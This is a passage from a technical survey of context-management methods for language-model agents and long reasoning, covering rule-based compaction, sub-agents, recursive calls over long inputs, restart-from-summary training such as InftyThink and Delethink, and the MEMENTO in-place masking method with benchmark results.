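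Cheaper runs also make repeated attempts affordable. Nguyen and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 three times on every task and used a small classifier to pick one result. With CliffCompaction, this solved 69.7% of the tasks for $58 in total, compared with 64.0% for $92 with the full context. The savings were smaller on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness, where the cost per task fell from $0.19 to $0.17 and the share of tasks solved fell by two percentage points.

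On KernelBench, agents try to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256,000-token window before completing 200 steps, and the resulting code ran 1.30 times as fast as the standard version. With CliffCompaction, it ran 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400. Most of this gain comes from being able to continue past the window limit, since ordinary summaries reached 3.47 times after 400 steps and cost $8.10 per problem, compared with $8.32 for CliffCompaction. A sliding window, which drops the oldest turns whenever space runs out, reached 2.86 times. It cost $21.52 per problem because each deletion invalidates most of the cached prompt.

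These tasks suit deletion by rule because the agent's work is saved on disk. A lesson the agent never wrote down, such as why an approach failed three compactions ago, cannot be recovered from disk. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their method with memory stores, which would keep such a lesson.

### Sub-agents

A harness can use sub-agents to keep much of a long history out of the main context, rather than cleaning it up afterwards. A sub-agent is a separate run of a model with its own context window. The main agent writes an instruction, the harness starts the sub-agent with it, and only the sub-agent's final message returns to the main context. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often return 1,000 to 2,000. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), the sub-agent receives the original task for reference, its own subtask, the available files and the results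 of earlier subtasks. It returns a brief summary and a list of any files that belong in the final answer.

The sub-agent's final report is also a lossy summary, but the sub-agent writes it to answer a given question. A detail left out as irrelevant to that subtask may matter to a later one, and the main agent never receives it.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested when it helps to give a subtask to a sub-agent, using 64 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies written instructions for parts of each task. The harness either loaded these instructions into the main context or gave them to a sub-agent. With the original instructions, which rarely specify what a subtask needs and what it should return, loading them into the main context worked at least as well as using sub-agents for every model. When new instructions specified both, sub-agents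 were more accurate, and smaller models gained the most.

For GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, sub-agents lowered the longest context on more than 80% of the tasks, but total token use rose because the main agent had to repeat information that each sub-agent lacked. The researchers derived the new instructions from successful runs on the same tasks, so the subtasks already had sensible boundaries, an advantage that an agent dividing an unfamiliar task doesn't have.

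According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. They are less effective for work whose parts depend closely on one another, such as coding.

### Long input as a variable

The main agent has to write out each instruction to a sub-agent, so it can't delegate thousands of small reading tasks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses program code to make the calls instead. The harness loads the long input into a Python session as a variable and gives the model only the input's length, its first few characters and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that searches the variable or splits it into pieces, and this code can call a language model on each piece.

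Suppose the input is a list of 5,000 questions and the task is to count those about places. The code splits the list into batches, asks a model to label the questions in each batch, stores the labels in another variable and adds them up. The main model reads only what the code prints, not the full list. The harness also limits this output. The prompt in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) sets the limit at about 20,000 characters per block of code. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the context window.

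The table shows scores for GPT-5. The research questions in BrowseComp-Plus depend on a few documents among a thousand. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly every pair of lines.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
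| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Variable, without calls to other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Variable, with calls to other models | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

An ordinary coding agent with the input in a file did as well as the more elaborate system at finding a few documents. The calls inside loops helped when the answer depended on almost every line. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs comes from letting code do the systematic comparison and has little to do with running out of space, since the input fits easily into GPT-5's window. The figures for repeated summaries are probably too low, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries and GPT-5 only gave the final answer.

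The method also raised GPT-5.2's overall score on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its scores in logic and chess rose by a large margin, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems brought the mathematics score up to 32.0%, so a model that divides a problem badly can do worse than one that reasons straight through it.

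A call can itself start a Python session and make further calls. With GPT-5, allowing three levels of calls instead of one raised the score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 76.0. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, allowing two levels instead of one lowered the score on OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute to frequent syntax errors that spread to the lower levels. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports similar trouble with DeepSeek v3.2. One level of calls raised its score on OOLONG from 0% to 42.1%. But on a simple search for a planted string, the method cut accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per question from 3.6 seconds to as much as 344.5. These figures come from one run of 20 questions per condition.

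### Costs, assumptions and recovery

Most of these parts work without retraining the model, and CliffCompaction can run as a proxy between a closed harness such as Claude Code and the model. But models often use the tools badly without training. When Yang and colleagues left the memory tools available during compaction, the untrained model responded to about a third of the requests for a MemGPT-style summary by calling a memory tool instead. Training raised GrepMem's score on the Log questions from 75.0% to 95.3%. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained the small model Qwen3-8B on only 1,000 examples and improved its use of the Python session by a median of 28%.

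The surrounding code can also fail in ways that look like failures of the model. Yang and colleagues' first test harness discarded a summary whenever the model wrote it in its reasoning and made a tool call instead of replying, so they had to repeat many of their evaluations. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that at first gave sub-agents the same tools as the main agent. Both then tried to update the task list at the same time, so the developers took those tools away from the sub-agents.

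Anthropic notes that fetching text while the agent works is slower than preparing it in advance. MemGPT-style memory needed an average of 391 model calls for each ContextBench stream, compared with 154 for GrepMem and 114 for SUPO. But a log doesn't always add time. GrepMem took 38 minutes per KV stream, compared with 61 for SUPO, because GrepMem's summaries were shorter. Each sub-agent also has to prefill a new context. *SmoothAgent* (2026) hides much of that delay by loading the sub-agent's fixed instructions while the main agent is still writing the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's system made its calls one after another, and running them in parallel would probably save a lot of time.

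Hand-written rules also contain assumptions about what matters. CliffCompaction's limit of 500 characters relies on the agent being able to obtain any longer result again. This is possible for a file in a code repository, but not for a web page that has since changed. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) gives a personal assistant a "retention gate" that admits only lasting facts about the user, reusable procedures and the outcomes of the user's tasks. It excludes details about other people, even if the user mentions them, so a friend's food allergy would not enter the organised memory. If nothing in a passage passes the gate, the model saves the passage in raw form, so it might still be found later.

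In return, developers can check much more of what happened. CliffCompaction keeps only text copied from the original, so a simple text comparison can verify it. GrepMem's log contains both the summaries and the text they replaced, so a person can see what a summary left out, and the model can recover it with the same search. With Recursive Language Models, the code shows which parts of the input the program selected. A-MEM is harder to check because each rewritten description replaces the old one. Developers can verify a sub-agent's report only if the harness saves the work behind it.

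A complete log also keeps details that a summary might have dropped, including private information that a user typed or a tool returned. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend access controls and rules about how long to keep the log. Deleting entries protects the user but makes that part of the history unrecoverable.

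## Models trained to restart from their own written summary

Developers can also train a model to manage its own long chain of reasoning. The model stops at intervals, writes a summary of what it will need, and restarts from that summary.

*InftyThink* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. In the first round, the model receives the question, reasons for up to a few thousand tokens and writes a summary. A small program then discards the reasoning and its KV cache, and starts a new round with only the question and the summary in the prompt. The model reasons further and writes a new summary, which replaces the old one. Once it has a solution, which may happen in the first round if the problem is easy, it writes the final answer instead of a summary and the loop ends.

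### How the cost grows

Because each new token attends to all earlier ones, an unbroken trace of L tokens requires about

1 + 2 + … + L ≈ L² / 2

comparisons in each attention head. With restarts, suppose the context grows to C tokens in each round, of which m tokens are carried over from the round before. Each round adds C − m new tokens and takes about C² / 2 comparisons, including those for reading the carry-over. The total for L tokens of reasoning is then about

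L / (C − m) × C² / 2

Since C and m are fixed, the cost grows in proportion to L.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) used a C of 8,192 and an m of 4,096, so the total attention work is 8,192 × L. By this count, restarting takes less work than a single trace once the reasoning exceeds 16,384 tokens, and a sixth of the work at 98,304. The real break-even point comes later because the carried tokens also pass through the model's other layers a second time. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Aghajohari and colleagues put the break-even point at about 30,000 tokens and calculate a 17-fold saving at a million.

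Restarts can save time even below that point, because a small cache makes decoding faster. When the researchers trained the model with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, generating a batch took 130 seconds instead of 170, but updating the weights took 80 seconds instead of 70. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, they estimate that training on one H100 would take 7 months instead of 27.

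### Four versions of the loop

Three later methods change what the model carries over or how it is trained to do so. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning. *Accordion-Thinking* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps every summary instead of only the latest. Delethink, by Aghajohari and colleagues, carries over the end of the reasoning itself instead of a separate summary.

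| Method | What carries over | What ends a stretch | Longest stretch, in tokens | Rounds allowed | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InftyThink | Latest summary | The model | About 4,000 | 10 | Supervised examples |
| InftyThink+ | Latest summary, about 1,000 tokens | The model | About 6,000 | 5 in training | Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning |
| Accordion-Thinking | All summaries so far | The model | 6,144 | 6 in training | Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning |
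| Delethink | Last 4,096 tokens, unedited | A fixed limit | 8,192, then 4,096 | 5 in training | Reinforcement learning only |

Yan, Shen and colleagues built the training data for InftyThink from OpenR1-Math, a collection of 220,000 mathematics solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They cut the reasoning in each solution into segments at sentence or paragraph boundaries, and used Llama-3.3-70B to summarise all the reasoning up to the end of each segment. Each segment became one of 333,000 training examples, with the question and previous summary as input and the segment and updated summary as output. They trained seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared each with a copy trained on the original solutions.

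Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 44.0% with InftyThink and 32.9% without it on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 53.0% with InftyThink and 43.9% without. On average across all the tests, it wrote more tokens with InftyThink but finished sooner. Larger models gained less, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models scored slightly lower with InftyThink than without it on the easier MATH500 problems.

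Some of the gain may come from avoiding long contexts. Developers often pretrain models on windows of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and only 54% of the OpenR1-Math samples are shorter than 4,000 tokens. A copy of the model trained in the ordinary way therefore has to reason at lengths its pretraining did not prepare it for. Adjusting the model's position encoding to handle longer text also helped, but less than InftyThink.

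Instructions alone did not reproduce InftyThink's result. The researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary traces, stopped it every 4,000 tokens and told it to continue from a summary of its work. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 34.7% to 26.8% when it wrote the summaries itself and to 31.9% when Llama-3.3-70B wrote them. The InftyThink version scored 35.5%. Since a much larger summariser recovered only part of the loss, the model probably also has to learn how to continue from a summary.

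### What reinforcement learning adds

Supervised examples teach a model the format, but not whether a given summary will lead to a correct answer. Yan, Jiang and colleagues first trained a model on supervised examples made from the OpenThoughts-114K dataset. They then used GRPO on about 40,000 competition problems, where all rounds shared a reward for the final answer. The section on reinforcement learning explains how such rewards reach the summary tokens.

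With InftyThink+, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME24 rose from 29.5% after the supervised stage to 50.9% after reinforcement learning, compared with 38.8% for the same kind of training with unbroken reasoning. Across four benchmarks, InftyThink+ averaged 54.0% and took 100 seconds per problem, while unbroken reasoning averaged 47.3% and took 149 seconds, even though InftyThink+ wrote about 20,000 tokens instead of 14,500. With Qwen3-4B-Base, InftyThink+ led by only 1.6 points (58.7% against 57.1%) but took half as long. The saving in time therefore looks more dependable than the gain in accuracy.

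A second version of the reward favours answers that take fewer rounds. If the model needs n rounds, the program multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

1 − ((n − 1) / 5)²

The reward is 1 for a correct answer in one round and 0.36 for a correct answer that takes all five. With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average time fell to 48 seconds and its accuracy fell to 50.6%.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues also replaced the model's summaries with ones by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a larger general-purpose model. Before reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on AIME24 from 29.5% to 32.4%, but afterwards it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. Forcing the trained model to summarise every 5,000 tokens, instead of when it chose to, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Each difference is less than one problem in 30, but both changes also lowered the trained model's accuracy on two other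 competition sets. Training seems to have fitted the summaries to the model that reads them, so a better general summariser no longer helps.

### Keeping every summary, or writing none

Accordion-Thinking keeps all summaries in the context and deletes only the detailed reasoning between them, to reduce the risk that a new summary drops an earlier fact. The context therefore grows a little with every step, so compute does not scale strictly linearly, but this matters little with at most six steps.

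Yang, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 divide 10,000 mathematics traces into steps and add a summary to each step. About 3,900 traces passed the researchers' format checks and were combined with ordinary traces for supervised training. The researchers had to tell DeepSeek-V3.2 explicitly to write complete summaries, because with looser instructions the trained models wrote summaries such as "I calculated the result", which contained nothing the next step could use.

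The same model can run with the deletion switched on, which is called folding, or with its full context. Comparing the two shows how much the deletion reduces accuracy. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full context | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, folded | Qwen3-4B-Base, full context | Qwen3-4B-Base, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 48.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
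| Reinforcement learning with full context | 52.2 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning in both modes | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 |

After supervised training, folding lowered scores by 2.8 to 4.9 points. Reinforcement learning with the full context improved the reasoning but left much of that gap, while reinforcement learning with folding nearly eliminated it. On AIME24, the 4-billion-parameter model's longest context fell from 12,300 tokens to 5,700. On a chip limited to 48 GB of memory, the model generated 5,888 tokens per second across many simultaneous requests, compared with 1,483 for the full-context model.

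Delethink is simpler still. At the end of each chunk, the program keeps the question, the first 100 tokens of the first chunk (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096 tokens word for word. The model isn't told to summarise, but during training it earns a reward only if the text near the end of each chunk contains enough information to reach the right answer.

Aghajohari and colleagues used Delethink to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the same set of problems, without supervised examples. With a total of 24,000 tokens, the Delethink model matched or slightly exceeded a model trained on unbroken reasoning of that length. When both were allowed to reason for longer than in training, the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model stopped improving near its training limit. After 150 more training steps on harder problems, with up to 96,000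 tokens per problem, the Delethink model scored 49% on AIME24 and used 36,000 tokens on average.

Larger models can do much of this without training. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B nearly matched its ordinary accuracy, and Qwen3-30B-A3B equalled or exceeded its own. Crosswords were harder, because the words a model has already found can be missing from the text carried into the next chunk. Both models did about as well as usual on 7-by-7 grids but worse on 14-by-14 grids.

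Yang, Guo and colleagues also trained their own two models with Delethink. These averaged 52.3 and 51.5, compared with 52.7 and 52.1 for models trained only with folding. For mathematics problems of this length, a written summary therefore seems to give little more accuracy than keeping the last few thousand tokens of reasoning. Its main advantages are that it takes up less context and is easier for a person to follow.

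### Tool results and long documents

The same loop works for text from outside the model. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to rewrite a short internal state at every turn. The state contains the agent's reasoning and the facts it keeps. The agent then sends a search query or gives its answer. When the search result arrives, the agent writes a new state that combines the result with the old state and query, and the harness deletes the older text. The context never holds more than two states, two queries and one search result. The harness also adds the number of remaining turns to the context, since the agent can no longer work it out from its history.

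Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that combine two questions and tested it on tasks with up to sixteen. The table gives the average number of questions answered exactly right and the largest context used.

| Questions per task | MEM1, correct | MEM1, largest context | Qwen2.5-14B with full history, correct | Qwen2.5-14B, largest context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 640 tokens | 0.73 | 1,560 tokens |
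| 8 | 1.87 | 801 tokens | 1.55 | 4,470 tokens |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1,040 tokens | 0.57 | 3,840 tokens |

Given sixteen questions in one task, MEM1 answered 3.5 times as many correctly as a model twice its size, and took 8.7 seconds compared with the larger model's 29.7. Its context stayed small, but it got only two of the sixteen right, barely more than when it had eight to answer. The limit of 20 turns per task may be partly responsible, because it is too low for sixteen questions that each need several searches.

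Training made a large difference. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B with the same prompt and deletions answered 0.40 of the sixteen questions. On single questions, a version trained to imitate GPT-4o's runs scored 30.2%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 40.5%.

*MemAgent* (2025) applies the idea to long documents. The model reads a document in pieces and overwrites a fixed-size memory after each one, within a context of about 8,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning on inputs of 60,000 tokens, the model could handle inputs of up to 3.5 million.

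### What a bounded context can compute

However long a model reasons, its context must still hold everything the next step needs. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, studied which problems a model can solve under this constraint. Their method erases finished work in nested pieces, much as a computer program frees memory when a function returns. The model writes a marker to open a subproblem, works on it, and then writes a separator, the answer and a closing marker. A program applies this rule:

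earlier text + opening marker + working + separator + answer + closing marker → earlier text + answer

The cached entries for the earlier text remain valid, so the model has to reprocess only the answer. Subproblems can be nested, and each leaves behind only its answer.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch with a window of 2,048 tokens. One task was 3-SAT, which asks whether any choice of true or false for a set of variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. A model with 10.6 million parameters solved all 100 test problems with ten variables when it used erasure. Without erasure, it got 50% right, no better than guessing. Another task was Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about five houses determine who owns the fish. A model with 25 million parameters scored 97% with erasure and 25% without. Erasure cut the longest sequence for this puzzle from 151,192 tokens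 to 3,335. That still exceeded the window, so the researchers truncated the longest cases.

Yang, Srebro and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, using a number of tokens proportional to T and a context proportional to S. Without erasure, the context has to grow with T. The difference is large for problems that need much more time than memory, such as a search through every assignment in 3-SAT, which can take exponentially many steps but has to store only its current position.

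If the context can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, a model that can erase text from its context can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, while a model that keeps its whole trace can solve only those in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

The proof uses a form of the restart loop in which the model simulates the computation for a while, writes out its current state, and deletes everything else. Writing out an S-token state after each of T steps would take about T × S tokens, so the model does it only when the text is more than twice as long as the state. This keeps rewriting time proportional to the number of steps simulated. InftyThink+ similarly writes a 1,000-token summary for about every 6,000 tokens of reasoning.

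The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. It also assumes an idealised form of attention and no mistakes in the generated text. PENCIL's training traces came from algorithms that solve the problems and already determine which work is finished. An attempted proof in ordinary language has no rule for determining this, and an abandoned idea may matter later. The test problems were also tiny, with ten variables and therefore only 1,024 possible assignments.

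Yang, Srebro and colleagues did not apply the method to a large pretrained model. Others have tested restart methods on such models, including Delethink, which fixes the size of the carry-over, and Accordion-Thinking, which lets it grow, but over at most six steps in training. The theorem requires the context to grow with the memory a problem needs. These methods may succeed on competition mathematics only because those problems require little memory, and Delethink's lower scores on larger crosswords fit that explanation.

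## Compressing in place: the MEMENTO method

MEMENTO (Kontonis et al.) masks finished reasoning in place, unlike the restart methods. The model writes its whole trace in one generation and does not reprocess its summaries as new input.

### Masking a finished block

A MEMENTO model alternates between blocks of reasoning and short summaries. It writes a marker to open a block, reasons for perhaps a thousand tokens and closes the block. It then writes a summary while it can still attend to the whole block. When it writes the marker that ends the summary, the software removes the block's cache entries. From then on, the model can attend only to the question, the summaries so far and the block it is working on.

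One competition problem that Qwen3-32B solved this way asks for the sum of the tenth terms of all arithmetic sequences of integers that start with 4 and contain both 24 and 34. In its first block, the model worked out the conditions on the common difference d. Its summary recorded that d must divide both 20 and 30, which leaves 1, 2, 5 and 10. The rest of the solution needs nothing else from the block. The tenth term is 4 + 9d, so the answer is 13 + 22 + 49 + 94 = 178.

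After a restart, the next round would start from the same words, but the model would compute the summary's keys and values without the block. MEMENTO keeps the keys and values computed while the block was still visible, so they can hold information that the summary's words leave out. The section on what a human reader can see describes a test in which recomputing them from the text alone lowered accuracy on AIME24 by 15 points.

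Like Accordion-Thinking, MEMENTO keeps every summary, so the cache still grows with the trace, but slowly. In the training data, an average block has about 1,150 tokens and its summary has 194. A trace with 10,900 tokens of reasoning produces about 1,850 tokens of summaries, so even in the last block the model attends to roughly 3,000 tokens plus the question.

Removing entries from the middle of a cache is harder than starting an empty one. Kontonis and colleagues found no production software that could hide text according to what the model had just written, so they modified vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Their version detects the markers, copies the surviving entries into adjacent slots and frees the remaining memory. The usual attention code then runs unchanged because it never receives the deleted entries. A setting lets developers keep the last few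 blocks visible and delete only older ones.

### Building the training data

The model needs examples of reasoning with blocks and summaries. Kontonis and colleagues took 228,000 traces from OpenThoughts-v3, a public collection written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. About 54% of the traces concern mathematics, 27% science and 19% code. They first asked a leading model to divide whole traces into coherent blocks, but it did this badly because it had to weigh the meaning of each cut against the sizes of all the blocks at once. They therefore split the job into smaller steps and published the resulting dataset as OpenMementos.

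A program first splits each trace into sentences. It keeps code listings and multi-line equations whole, and joins fragments that belong together, such as a sentence ending in a colon and the one after it. This reduces the average number of possible cuts per trace from 397 to 187.

A language model from the GPT-5 series then scores every remaining boundary from 0 (the middle of a thought) to 3 (a major change of direction). It reads a window of consecutive sentences at a time, and its instructions forbid high scores inside a calculation. In one geometry trace, the boundaries within a worked example scored 0. The boundary that scored 3 came where the model solving the problem had reached a suspiciously trivial answer and began to question its interpretation of the problem.

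An algorithm chooses the cuts. For a division into K blocks, it maximises

(1 / K) × (sum of the scores at the cuts) − λ × σ / μ

Here μ is the mean length of the blocks, σ is the standard deviation of their lengths, and λ is 0.5. Every block must have at least 200 tokens. The second term penalises uneven blocks, and because it uses the ratio of σ to μ, it works the same way for short and long traces. Suppose a trace of 6,000 tokens has two boundaries that score 3 each, but cutting there gives blocks of 200, 200 and 5,600 tokens. The first term is 6 / 3 = 2 and the penalty is about 0.64, for a total of 1.36. Two boundaries that score 2.5 each but give three equal blocks have no penalty and total 1.67, so the algorithm chooses them. Without the penalty, it could leave one very long block, which would keep the cache large for most of the trace.

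A GPT-5 model next writes a summary for each block. Its prompt asks for a compact record of the state of the reasoning, with definitions, formulas, intermediate values, chosen methods and important failed attempts. The summariser may not correct errors or derive anything new. A second call acts as a judge and gives each summary up to ten points:

| What the judge checks | Points |
|---|---|
| Key formulas, copied exactly | 3 |
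| Important numerical values | 2 |
| Names of the methods used | 2 |
| Results of any checks | 1 |
| Nothing invented or wrong | 1 |
| Findings before process | 1 |

A summary that scores fewer than eight points goes back to the summariser with specific comments. Only 28% of first attempts reached eight points, and 92% did after refinement. More rounds made the summaries longer without improving them much.

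One 876-token block comes from a problem about a basketball play-off series between teams A and B. The home team changes with every game and wins with probability 0.6. The task is to find the probability that each team has three wins after six games. The first summary included this target, the home advantage and the method proposed in the reasoning, dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller cases. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 because it left out the formulas needed to apply the method.

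The second summary scored 8. It defined f(n, a, b) as the probability that A has a wins and B has b wins after n games, with f(0, 0, 0) = 1 and the target f(6, 3, 3). It also gave the rule for games at A's home:

f(n, a, b) = 0.6 × f(n − 1, a − 1, b) + 0.4 × f(n − 1, a, b − 1)

For games at B's home, the two probabilities swap. A model with only this summary can start calculating at once, whereas a model with only the first summary would have to derive the rule again.

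The pass rates somewhat overstate the pipeline's quality because the judge that measured them also provided the feedback for fixing the summaries. When GPT-5.5, which had no part in making the data, graded summaries for 120 problems, the average score rose from 5.04 to 7.47, a clear improvement but still below the pass mark.

Training on summaries with better grades may not lead to a better model, either. Kontonis and colleagues kept the problems and block boundaries fixed and had two open-weight models write the summaries in a single attempt. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 traces from each source.

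| Summaries by | Attempts | GPT-5.5's grade | Mean length in characters | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and 5.2 | Up to 2 | 7.47 | 604 | 57.7 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 6.68 | 447 | 57.3 | 56.6 | 67.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 | 7.46 | 453 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 70.2 |

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The refined summaries, which are also the longest, show no advantage in accuracy, though most of the differences are within the margin of error. DeepSeek's summaries got lower grades mainly because they paraphrased formulas, which did not visibly harm the trained model. The experiment doesn't settle whether refinement is worthwhile for the GPT-5 models, because nobody trained a model on those models' first attempts. It suggests that a developer could build similar summaries with open models and without the second round, although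 a GPT-5 model still scored the boundaries.

### Training in two stages

Training adds four special tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark the start and end of each block and each summary. Each token's embedding starts as the average of the embeddings of related ordinary words, plus a little random noise. For the token that opens a block, these words include "block", "start" and "section".

In the first stage, the model trains on the annotated traces with full attention. It learns when to end a block and what a summary looks like, but it can still attend to all its earlier reasoning, so a poor summary doesn't make its later predictions worse. The second stage uses the same examples but hides each finished block from the text after its summary, so the model has to rely on what it stored in the summary to predict that text.

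Kontonis and colleagues explain in a post about the method why they use both stages. Training with full attention and hiding blocks only when the model is in use works to some extent, but during training the model never has to write summaries that can replace the reasoning. Hiding blocks from the start works badly because the model has to learn the format, compression and reasoning from summaries at once.

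Models that already reason well need only these two stages. For them, the researchers used about 31,000 of the 228,000 traces, each at most 32,768 tokens long, and trained on them five times in each stage. Qwen2.5-7B had no training in long reasoning, so it was first trained on ordinary reasoning traces, after which it scored 38.0% on AIME24. Its score rose to 44.7% after the first MEMENTO stage, with full attention, but fell to 32.7% after the second, with blocks hidden. The loss on AIME24 therefore came with hiding blocks rather than from the format itself. On GPQA Diamond, the final version scored 45.5%, the highest of any version the researchers tried.

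### Accuracy and peak memory

Training a strong model on another model's traces can lower its accuracy even without compression. The traces here came from QwQ-32B, which is older than several of the models in the experiments and often weaker. Kontonis and colleagues therefore also trained a control version of each model on the original traces, without blocks or summaries. Comparing MEMENTO with the control separates the effect of compression from the effect of the data.

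The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The competition column is an average over eleven mathematics contests, including AIME 2026. Peak cache is the most memory the KV cache uses while the model answers an AIME 2026 problem.

| Model | Version | AIME 2026 | Eleven competitions | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | Peak cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 66.8 | 54.3 | 61.4 | 73.1 | 2.41 GB |
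| Qwen3-8B | Control | 64.7 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 70.0 | 2.59 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | MEMENTO | 57.3 | 45.1 | 55.8 | 66.5 | 1.02 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | MEMENTO plus reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 68.8 | 1.45 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | Base | 75.2 | 62.7 | 65.9 | 78.0 | 3.24 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | Control | 74.1 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 75.3 | 3.83 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | MEMENTO | 72.6 | 56.2 | 62.1 | 74.0 | 1.67 GB |

MEMENTO cut the peak cache size by more than half for the smaller model and by almost half for the larger one. The smaller model's peak fell from about 16,300 tokens to 6,900, at 147,456 bytes per token.

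In their post, the researchers attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the mismatch between the training traces and the model. The control runs only partly support this. Qwen3-8B lost an average of 6.3 points across the four tests in the table and the easier MATH-500, and a little over half of that loss appears only when the model compresses. On AIME 2026, the control accounts for a smaller share of the loss, 2.1 of the 9.5 points.

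Compression itself lowered scores less in larger models. The average loss relative to the control over the same five tests was 3.3 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.3 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning and 1.7 for Qwen3-32B. Only two of these models belong to the same family, so this is weak evidence of a trend at best.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss for Qwen3-8B. Kontonis and colleagues trained the MEMENTO version for 350 steps on mathematics problems, keeping blocks hidden throughout and rewarding only correct answers. It then matched the control on AIME 2026 and stayed about two points below the base model. But reinforcement learning usually also improves models that reason in one unbroken trace, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not train such a model in the same way for comparison. The result therefore shows that a compressed model can regain lost accuracy,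 but not that compression has no effect on accuracy.

### Consistency and ability

A model that scores lower may have lost the ability to solve some problems, or it may solve the same problems less often. To find out which, Kontonis and colleagues had each model make 64 attempts at every problem from AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. The pass@64 measure counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct.

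By this measure, the base and MEMENTO models differed by 2.6 points on average, which is less than one problem in a set of 30. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-8B solved 90.0% of the problems with MEMENTO and 86.7% without it, although MEMENTO lowered its single-attempt accuracy by 9.5 points. The two versions also solved nearly the same problems. On average, 96.4% of the problems solved by either version were solved by both.

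Majority voting gives a stricter test, because the correct answer has to be the most common one and not merely appear once. With three attempts per problem, every MEMENTO model matched or exceeded its base model's accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2026. The researchers report that two attempts were sometimes enough, which is odd. If each attempt is correct with probability p and a coin toss settles disagreements, the expected accuracy of two votes is

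p² + 2p(1 − p) × ½ = p

This is the same as for one attempt. Two votes can help only if attempts that never reached an answer don't count, so the reported gain may come from traces that ran out of tokens or from chance.

These results make it unlikely that compression leaves a model unable to solve whole types of problem, at least in competition mathematics. They also explain why reinforcement learning worked so quickly, since it makes correct solutions more likely when the model already produces some. The lower consistency is still a loss for a user who wants one answer. Making up for it by voting over three attempts uses up much of the saving, and a base model would also improve with three votes.

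### Where the savings shrink

During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded only for correct answers and learned to write fewer, longer blocks. This makes sense because longer blocks keep detail available for longer, but they also fill the cache. The researchers limited blocks to 7,000 tokens, after which the software inserts the closing marker. Even so, peak cache on AIME 2026 rose from 1.02 to 1.45 GB. They also tried rewarding efficiency, but training became less stable.

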